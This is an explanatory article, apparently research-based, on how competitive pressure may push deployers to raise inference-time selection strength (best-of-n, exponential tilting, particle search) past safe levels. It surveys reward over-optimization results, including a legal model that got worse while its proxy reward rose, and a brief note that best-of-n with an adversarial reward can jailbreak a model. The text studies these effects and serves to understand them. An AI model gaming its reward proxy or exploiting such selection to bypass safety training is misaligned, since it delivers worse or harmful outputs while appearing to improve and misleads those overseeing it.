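# Competitive Pressure to Raise Optimization Strength Beyond Safe Levels

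## What optimization strength is and how a deployer raises it

Optimization strength, for a language model, is how hard the deployer (whoever runs the model for users) selects outputs for a high score. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and each run draws one at random. The deployer can therefore draw several answers, score each with a program, and pass on one that scored well. Some selection usually improves the answers, but much more can make them worse, because the score only estimates quality and a hard enough search for high scores turns up answers whose scores overstate their quality.

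Deployers also compete for customers, who are drawn by a higher place on a public benchmark or better user ratings. Selecting harder can improve either without training a new model. Competition may therefore push deployers past the strength at which selection is still safe, and a deployer who stays below it may not be able to keep up with one who doesn't. Whether this happens depends on what the settings are, what each one does at its maximum, and what "safe" means as a limit on them.

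### Base model, proxy reward, true reward

The base model is the model the deployer samples from before any selection, and p0(x) is the probability it gives to output x. The proxy reward r(x) is the computable score the deployer uses to select outputs. It might be a user rating or a test result, but usually it comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The true reward is the quality that the proxy stands in for.

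The gap between proxy reward and true reward is hard to study because nobody can compute true reward directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in its place. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then select answers by a small model's score and check how the gold model scored them. So "true reward" in an experiment often means the score of a bigger model, which also imitates human judgment imperfectly.

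### The tilted distribution

A search for reward with nothing to restrain it would end at the single highest-scoring output. The standard objective adds a charge for moving away from the base model. It looks for the distribution p that will

maximize E[r(x)] − (1/β)·KL(p ‖ p0)

where E is the average over outputs drawn from p. KL divergence is the average, over those same outputs, of ln(p(x)/p0(x)). It is zero when p and p0 agree, and its unit is the nat: at 1 nat, a typical selected output is about 2.7 times as probable under p as it was under the base model. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets the price of drift, and a high β makes drift cheap. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026), which applies the same objective to diffusion models, gives the purpose of the KL term as preventing over-optimization of the reward.

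The solution is the tilted distribution,

p(x) ∝ p0(x)·exp(β·r(x))

Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a constant Z rescales everything to add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, call it pβ and substitute it into the definition of KL divergence. For any candidate p, the objective then rearranges to

(1/β)·ln Z − (1/β)·KL(p ‖ pβ)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals pβ. At β = 0, the tilt does not change the base model. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves onto the output with the highest proxy reward.

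A toy case from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows how fast this happens. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and proxy rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the rarest output has the highest proxy reward. Under the formula, its probability rises from 5% to about 20% at β = 2, about 70% at β = 5 and about 99% at β = 10.

The tilted distribution is easy to calculate for three outputs but infeasible to calculate for a real language model. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains, choosing even the next token (a word or fragment of one) from this distribution would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. A deployer can instead draw samples from the base model and score them.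 The practical methods use such samples to approximate the tilt, and each has its own setting for strength.

### Inverse temperature and number of samples

The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n outputs independently and return the one with the highest proxy reward. Soft best-of-n replaces the last step with a lottery. It picks one of the n outputs at random, with probability proportional to exp(β·r(x)), so the deployer now has two settings, n and β. (The letters vary between papers. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* λ is a temperature, so the strong end is λ → 0, while Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse temperature and their strong end is λ → ∞.)

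Raising β with n fixed makes the lottery more lopsided until the top scorer always wins, which is plain best-of-n, and raising β further changes nothing. In the three-output model with n = 4, the rare, best output is missing from all four draws 81% of the time, and no β can select an output that was never drawn. Its share therefore cannot exceed 18.5%, whereas the true tilt at β = 5 would give it 70%. A deployer who sets β = 10 with four samples is running something close to best-of-4.

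If a deployer raises n instead and keeps β fixed, soft best-of-n converges to the tilted distribution for that β, with a KL gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Approaching the true maximum of the proxy requires raising both, and n must exceed roughly one over the base probability of the best output. That threshold is 20 in the toy case, but it could be astronomically large for a long answer that the base model would almost never write.

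*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also shows that if proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n stays within ε nats of the tilted distribution as long as β is at most ln(1 + 4nε). For a gap of 0.1 nats, 16 samples cover β up to about 2, and 1,000 samples cover it up to about 6. This is only a sufficient condition, so the approximation may sometimes hold at larger β, but n must grow exponentially with β to maintain the guarantee.

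### What best-of-n does to the output

Best-of-n has only the one setting, and its effect has a neat closed form. Let Q(x) be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score no higher than x. The best of n draws falls at or below rank v only if all n of them do, which has probability v^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·v^(n−1), and so, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it, the best-of-n distribution is

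p(x) = n·Q(x)^(n−1)·p0(x)

Since Q^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1)·ln Q), this is a tilted distribution with ln Q as the reward and n − 1 as the inverse temperature. Drawing more samples is therefore another way to raise β, except that the tilt depends on an output's rank rather than its raw score.

Averaging ln(n·v^(n−1)) over the winner's rank v gives the KL divergence from the base model, ln n − (n−1)/n. The win rate, which is how often the selected output beats one fresh sample from the base model on proxy reward, is n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the intuition that if n of n + 1 samples go to best-of-n and one goes to the base model, each sample is equally likely to score highest.

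| n | KL divergence from the base model (nats) | Win rate against one base sample, under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 adds 2.7 nats of drift and raises the win rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The win rate is measured on the proxy, so even at 99.9%, true quality may have risen, stalled or fallen below the base model's. True reward typically rises and then falls as n increases.

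Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are upper bounds, correcting earlier work that had treated the KL expression as exact. The formulas come close to the real values when each individual output is improbable, so that the n draws rarely repeat. If the model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the KL divergence never passes ln 2 (0.69 nats) and the win rate never passes 75%, however large n gets. Something similar happened when Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, where the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. The table is therefore more accurate for essays than for one-line factual answers.

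Gui and colleagues calculated the highest win rate that any distribution could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n falls less than one percentage point short of it, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's base probability. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any output, or of any set of outputs such as all the dangerous ones, by at most n. This limit holds for every proxy, including a broken one or one that an attacker chose. The exact tilt has a looser limit of e^β when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and with unbounded rewards β alone sets no limit.

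### Search width

The methods described so far score finished answers. A deployer can also select while the model is still writing, by keeping several partial outputs and comparing them as they grow. The number of partial outputs kept is called the search width.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a particle method that holds K partial outputs and extends each by one token. It weights each output by how much the extension improved its prospects, according to a learned estimate of the eventual reward. It then draws K new partial outputs from the old ones in proportion to those weights, which duplicates the promising ones and drops the weak ones, and repeats the process until the answers are complete. If the base model generates the tokens and the resampling step is left out, the method reduces to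 soft best-of-n.

In particle search, the target is the base model's distribution multiplied by a fixed function of the reward, and the number of particles, K, only determines how closely the samples approximate it. Adding particles therefore brings the samples closer to the tilted distribution at the deployer's chosen β, but not past it. A close approximation can take many particles. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that the computation grows exponentially with the length of the reasoning when there is no guidance on partial outputs, and that a sufficiently consistent estimate of partial quality makes the growth polynomial.

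Blockwise best-of-K, a greedier method described in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), draws K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one that a learned scorer rates highest, and continues from there. If the block is as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n. With shorter blocks, it reached the same reward as best-of-n with K up to ten times smaller. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on 1,024 prompts. Selecting every 16 tokens with K = 4 gave a higher reward than best-of-16 over whole answers of up to 256 tokens, where the reward was the lowest of the several that the method balances. As K grows, blockwise best-of-K also does not level off at a fixed β. It converges on the block that the scorer rates highest, and the scorer adds a second learned approximation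 on top of the proxy.

A small K can therefore still allow a large drift. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound on KL divergence for blockwise selection is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. Sixteen blocks at K = 4 allow up to 16 × 0.64, or about 10 nats. Best-of-n over whole answers needs about 60,000 samples to drift that far, which is the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. The real drift may be well under the bound, but Mudgal and colleagues evaluated only KL values below 10 because policies beyond that point show significant signs of overfitting. The limit on how much more likely a harmful output can become also grows with the number of blocks. Each block can become at most four times as likely, so a sixteen-block answer can become up to 4^16, or roughly 4 billion, times as likely, which is too high a limit to be useful in practice.

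KL divergence is a good measure of optimization strength within one method, but not across methods. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods this way because reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the proxy reward, used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. A model can drift in ways that raise KL but have nothing to do with reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length between models that the measured KL did not reflect. The increase in proxy reward is a better, though still rough, way to compare deployers that use different methods.

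### Two meanings of "safe level"

The first meaning concerns quality. Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the strength beyond which true reward declines while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. Optimizing to the threshold gives a deployer the best answers possible with that proxy, and optimizing further makes the product worse by the deployer's own standard.

The second is a limit on harm: the highest strength at which dangerous or damaging outputs stay as rare as a regulator, the public or the company's own risk team will accept. For best-of-n, a deployer can use the n-fold ceiling to set this limit without knowing anything about the proxy. If the base model produces some kind of harmful answer once in a million requests, and the accepted rate is once in ten thousand, then any n up to 100 is within the limit. Beirami and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which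 bounds on drift could help compliance teams keep a served model near a safe reference model. They add that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model, meaning to get outputs its safety training should prevent. The ceiling is pessimistic, because the rate of harm comes near it only when harmful answers rank near the top of the proxy. A proxy that penalizes those answers will make them rarer.

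The two limits can differ because deployers ordinarily understand true reward as quality for the user or the customer. Suppose a company sells a tool that writes sales emails and selects drafts by predicted reply rate. Up to some strength, more selection benefits the customer by winning more replies and sales. But some drafts do better because they mislead recipients, and neither the proxy nor the true reward counts that harm. At the strength where true reward peaks, a small reduction in strength barely affects the customer. If harm to recipients is still increasing there, the reduction helps them more than it hurts the customer, so the strength that is best for everyone together is lower than the strength that is best for the customer. A fixed limit on harm can require an even lower strength.

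The safe level is the lower of the two limits. A deployer that can find the hacking threshold has its own reasons to stay below it, because going past it gives its customers worse answers. The deployer has no such reason to stop at a lower limit that protects other people, and stopping there means giving up quality that a competitor can still offer.

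## How true quality rises and then falls as strength increases

The winner of an auction usually overpays, because the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. Khalaf and colleagues point out that best-of-n sampling has the same problem, known as the winner's curse. An answer's proxy score combines its real quality with some error. The top scorer among n answers is probably good, but its score probably also contains an error in its favour, and that error tends to grow with n.

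This explains why the winning score overstates quality, but not why quality would ever fall. In the simplest case, quality never falls.

### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If we pick the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10, its proxy score averages about 2.2 and its true quality about 1.1. If we pick from 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. Both the true quality and the amount by which the proxy overestimates it roughly double.

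Gao and colleagues give the general formula. With both averages at zero, the expected true quality of an answer with proxy score c is

E[true | proxy = c] = c · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

The fraction is one half in the example. A noisier proxy makes it smaller but never negative, so with errors of this kind more selection always helps, if only a little. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

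When true quality falls, a different kind of error must be responsible. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, and hard selection turns up answers unlike any it learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Hard selection will then return very long answers that are no better than shorter ones.

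One question in their experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single draw from the base model gave a ramble about mussels, which the gold model scored at −0.52. The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30 was a sentence about stirring liquid. An answer about tornadoes won from 100 draws to 1,000, with the proxy score up to 0.90 and the gold score down to −0.34. At 30,000 draws, an answer about potholes won, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic, and the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, and here it rated the pothole answer above the sponge.

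### The over-optimization law

To find the average curve, Gao and colleagues used a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series and plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n, a formula with two fitted constants described the results:

R(d) = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the base model. a sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and b sets how quickly over-optimization reduces it. They chose this formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it with best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that their laws predict accurately.

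The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). The curve is a parabola, so the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, so doubling the distance takes far more samples. For illustration, a peak at d = 2 corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and the gain would vanish only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A deployer who used 1,500 samples, ten times the number at the peak, would lose about 7% of the peak gain. By this law, then, the average quality of best-of-n falls slowly as samples are added past the peak.

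The values of a and b depend largely on the proxy, and both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which is consistent with interpreting b as the proxy's weakness on unfamiliar answers. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons gave much better results.

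Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter base model with the 1.2-billion-parameter one, using the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only two sizes, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that upgrading the base model improves answers, while a better proxy is needed to apply more selection before quality falls.

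Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also made the gold reward rise and then fall, following the slightly different law R(d) = d(a − b·ln d). The gold reward peaked somewhat higher than it did with best-of-n. Penalizing KL divergence acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward available at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

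"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also describes the limits of its laws. The gold model and the proxy may share mistakes because both are reward models of the same family. Human labels can also differ from what people really want, and the experiments leave that error out. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and according to the paper, the laws might break down once models could. The laws are therefore more reliable as a description of ordinary selection than as a forecast for strong models.

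Similar curves appear even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, with seven settings for how far each could drift, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the drift grew. Many runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates about twice as closely as a parabola in KL, although a parabola in d was about as good.

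In these experiments, larger models over-optimized less, unlike in the comparison of base models above. The two results may be compatible, because direct methods use one network as both the policy and the reward model, so a larger model also predicts people's preferences better. Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the over-optimization.

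### Whether there is always one peak

A formula fitted to data cannot tell a deployer that a hump must appear. Khalaf and colleagues approach the question by theory. Rank all the base model's answers by proxy score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of

f(n) = ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Their theorem covers best-of-n and other methods that shift probability steadily towards higher ranks as strength grows. It states that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four regimes, which they tie to the slope of true reward at the two ends of the proxy ranking:

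| Regime | True reward as strength increases | Slope of r(u) at the bottom | Slope of r(u) at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | up | up |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | up | down |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | down | up |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | down | down |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the theorem shows that such methods inevitably improve true quality at first and then reduce it. The theorem is weaker, since a rise followed by a fall is only one of its four regimes. For best-of-n, whether true quality eventually falls as n grows depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them.

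Even in this weaker form, the theorem claims too much. It allows any bounded true reward, and some of those produce more than one turning point. Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and the good ones are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy score plus those in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is

0.8^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

This is 30% for one sample and 39% for two, drops to about 3% at n = 24, and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000. The proof applies a result about integrals of a fixed function, but the function here changes with n. The conclusion does hold if true reward has a single hump when plotted against proxy rank. That is a reasonable assumption for a proxy that is reliable on ordinary answers and misleading only at the extreme, but a deployer cannot simply assume it.

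The slope at the bottom is also a poor guide to how the curve starts, because a single sample can come from any rank. In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u^12·(1 − u), so true reward is nearly flat at the bottom of the ranking, climbs to a maximum near the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The slope at the bottom is zero, which does not count as "up" in the table. Yet under best-of-n, expected true reward rises and then falls. It is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, at more than three times its value for one sample. At n = 156 it is back to the single-sample value.

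### Finding the threshold

At the hacking threshold, a small increase in strength leaves true reward unchanged. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues turn this into the condition

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n·ln u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so adding a sample moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. With 12 samples, the dividing rank is the 92nd percentile. The threshold is the number of samples at which this shift stops raising true quality.

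For soft best-of-n with n fixed, the setting to tune is β. True quality peaks at the β where the covariance between true reward and proxy rank is zero. This covariance is taken over the n candidates, weighted by their chance of selection, and averaged over many draws. When it is zero, a higher proxy score among the candidates likely to be selected no longer goes with higher quality. With few candidates, the covariance may not reach zero at any β, and plain best-of-n is then the best the method can do.

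The same paper introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus a random number of extra ones, μ on average, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the exact tilted distribution. It has one setting, compared with two for soft best-of-n. The threshold where true quality stops rising is the μ at which r(u)·(u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)), averaged over the selected answers, is zero, where r(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy score u.

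HedgeTune, their calibration procedure, solves these conditions from data. The deployer collects a set of answers and scores each one twice, once with the proxy and once with something closer to true reward, such as a stronger judge model too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how true reward changes with the setting, and searches numerically for the setting where that change is zero. For best-of-n, it rounds the result to a whole number. The deployer does this once and doesn't need the language model's probabilities.

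HedgeTune uses a second set of scores, from a judge, to find the threshold, so it cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the proxy. It also looks for a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the best point if true reward has several peaks. Khalaf and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n, for which simple estimates of the slope proved numerically unstable.

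The researchers tested the idea in two ways. In the artificial test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers set the proxy equal to true reward except among the top scorers, where they reversed the order. This construction guarantees that true reward under best-of-n rises and then falls as n increases, and it did. Even when only the top 5% of scores were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onward.

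The more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard, and proxies of 44 million parameters. The proxies learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where hacking appeared, quality under the gold model peaked at some n and then fell, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the peak while avoiding the decline. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best choice was to use the base model unchanged. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the experiment shows that the method works but doesn't establish thresholds for today's models.

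### How much strength the preference data can support

HedgeTune takes the proxy as given. A deployer can also collect more preference data and train a better one, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much further that lets selection go. Their model has three quantities:

- M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. In each one, an annotator picks the better of two answers.
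- K is the KL budget, the most that the selected outputs may drift from the base model.
- p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It is a rough measure of how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

If true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then no method can gain more over the base model than

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

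Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A budget of K nats is enough to select roughly the best of e^K draws, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies about σ·√(2K) above the average. The other limit comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so selection can do no better than the best of those 2pM, which lies about σ·√(2·ln(2pM)) above the average.

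This is why they advise keeping K near ln(pM). A smaller K doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks selecting on the proxy's predictions for answers on which the data provide little information.

They also show that a deployer can come close to the bound by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the whole group. The gain then grows as √(min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), and for large budgets it is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Occasional wrong labels affect how much data is needed, but not the form of the result.

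The safe budget therefore grows with preference data, but slowly. Ten times as many comparisons raise ln(pM) by 2.3 nats, whatever p is, and raise the budget in the guaranteed construction by only half as much. The achievable gain grows even more slowly. If p were 0.01, using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, would raise ln(pM) from 1.8 to 8.0 and roughly double the gain. The budget looks larger when counted in samples instead of nats, since the matching n rises roughly in proportion to pM, but the later samples add very little.

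The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

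A curve in plain ln M explained 99.0%, so we can't tell from that proxy which of the two logarithmic forms is right. In the tests, the square root did better for the larger proxies with clean labels, while ln M did marginally better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The finding that returns to data are logarithmic looks solid, and it also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the exponential tilt and when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

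The advice on K has less direct support. The fits concern the height of the peak, not its position, and nobody can read p directly from a dataset. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding how much to raise a budget after collecting more data than for choosing the initial budget. The theory also assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, but the gold scores they inspected were somewhat skewed. No humans labelled any of the data.

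### When the peak never appears, or appears at once

In principle, a proxy can avoid the winner's curse altogether, and Aouad and colleagues use such a proxy in their proofs. It scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so an answer gets an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it, however impressive it looks. Under any selection rule, the average true reward of the selected answers then equals their average proxy reward. As optimization strength increases, true reward levels off rather than falling. Ordinary reward models do not lower the scores of unfamiliar answers in this way.

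True quality can also peak beyond the highest strength tested. Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no over-optimization in their 6.9-billion-parameter model when they trained it with a loss that keeps the model closer to its starting point. Their 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately with each of three training objectives.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning for 476 steps, and the model got worse almost from the beginning. Its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but the finished model was also worse than the original. On a separate set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly,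 and got right only 4 that the original had missed. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A low KL divergence is therefore no proof of safety if the proxy rewards the wrong thing.

The most serious exception concerns the size of the proxy's largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

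When proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average proxy reward by occasionally producing answers with extreme scores. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy score exceeds t is 1/t². If the model raises the share of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand, its average proxy reward goes up by at least about 1, while its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.006 nats. With a cutoff of one million, the same increase takes about 0.00001 nats. If the chance were e^(−t), the first change would take about 1 nat. In the heavy-tailed case, 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before, so true reward hardly changes, and the KL penalty meant to catch over-optimization is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

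Kwa and colleagues get a similar result for a rule closer to best-of-n, which keeps only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the surviving answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and true reward has no upper limit, this average grows without bound. The hump in the gold-reward experiments does not fit the light-tailed result, which suggests that real errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

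They then checked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 short texts from a chat model, as did the smaller model's scores on random text. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would use about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.03. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. They think future reward sources could have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed quantities are common. A deployer who selects on sales or page views may already have such a source.

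Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, because a few freak answers cannot produce an enormous average if no score can exceed 1. This protects the exponential tilt and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, both of which use the size of the score. It does not protect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the order unchanged, so the same freak answer wins.

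## How much of the gain moderate strength captures

A deployer who stops short of the hacking threshold gives up some quality, and how much depends on the shape of the curve below its peak. Under the over-optimization law for best-of-n, the loss is small because most of the gain comes early.

### The share of the peak gain

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted, R(d) = d(a − b·d), peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain equals a²/(4b). If a deployer goes only a fraction f of the way to the peak, then d = f·a/(2b), and substituting this into the law gives

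R = (a²/(4b))·(2f − f²)

Here a²/(4b) is the peak gain, and 2f − f² is the same as 1 − (1 − f)². So

share of the peak gain = 1 − (1 − f)²

The constants a and b drop out, so the result is the same for every proxy that follows the law. Going half the distance to the peak yields 75% of the peak gain. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this uses only a quarter of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak.

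Suppose true quality peaks at 1,000 samples. The KL formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n−1)/n, converts any number of samples into a distance:

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Distance, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 33% | 55% |
| 11 | 1.49 | 50% | 75% |
| 51 | 2.95 | 71% | 91% |
| 325 | 4.79 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 118% | 97% |

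Four samples give more than half of the gain reached at 1,000 samples, and going from 325 to 1,000 adds only the last 1%. These percentages are calculated from the fitted law rather than measured.

The share of the gain captured also depends on where the peak is. If it were at 60,000 samples instead of 1,000, four samples would capture 44% of the gain and 51 samples would capture 79%. A better proxy usually moves the peak to a higher sample count, so a deployer who keeps the sample count fixed while proxies improve gets a shrinking share of the available gain.

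The 75% figure also depends on the curve being a parabola in d. In the toy example from Khalaf and colleagues, quality peaks at 12 and 13 samples. A parabola with that peak would give three samples 77% of the gain, but the exact figure is 48%. For reinforcement learning, the law R(d) = d(a − b·ln d) gives a higher share than the parabola, f·(1 − ln f), which is 85% at half the distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this form probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The 75% figure is therefore a rule of thumb, and the real share could be well below it for some proxies.

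### Why each extra sample adds less

An extra sample changes the result only if it scores higher than every earlier one. After n samples, the chance of that is 1/(n + 1), which is one in five after four samples and about one in a thousand after 1,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the exact value of the next sample. With r(u) as the average true reward of answers at proxy rank u, going from n samples to n + 1 changes expected true reward by

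∫ u^n·(1 − u) dr(u)

The factor u^n is the chance that all n earlier answers rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one ranks above it. If the new answer outranks the old winner, the gain or loss is the difference in true quality between their two ranks. The product u^n(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the thousandth sample depends almost entirely on how true quality changes within the top few tenths of a percent of the proxy's ranking.

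Even a perfect proxy has diminishing returns. If quality follows a bell curve, a standard calculation gives the expected quality of the best of n draws, in standard deviations above the average:

| Samples | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Increasing the number of samples from one to four adds 1.03 standard deviations. Going from four to 16 adds 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. Going from 64 to 1,000, which is almost two more fourfold increases, adds 0.90.

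With a perfect proxy, though, four samples reach only about a third of the level that 1,000 reach, compared with 55% under the over-optimization law. The difference comes from the law's b·d term, which removes much of what the later samples would have added. Moderate strength therefore captures a large share of the gain partly because the proxy is bad at the top of its ranking. If the proxy were perfect, each sample would still add less than the one before, but a deployer who stopped at 16 would miss almost half of the gain.

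### Measured curves

Gui, Shao and colleagues also measured the curves with real reward models. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and checked what fraction of the selected answers were correct as n increased. Because a math answer is either right or wrong, true reward here does not depend on a larger reward model.

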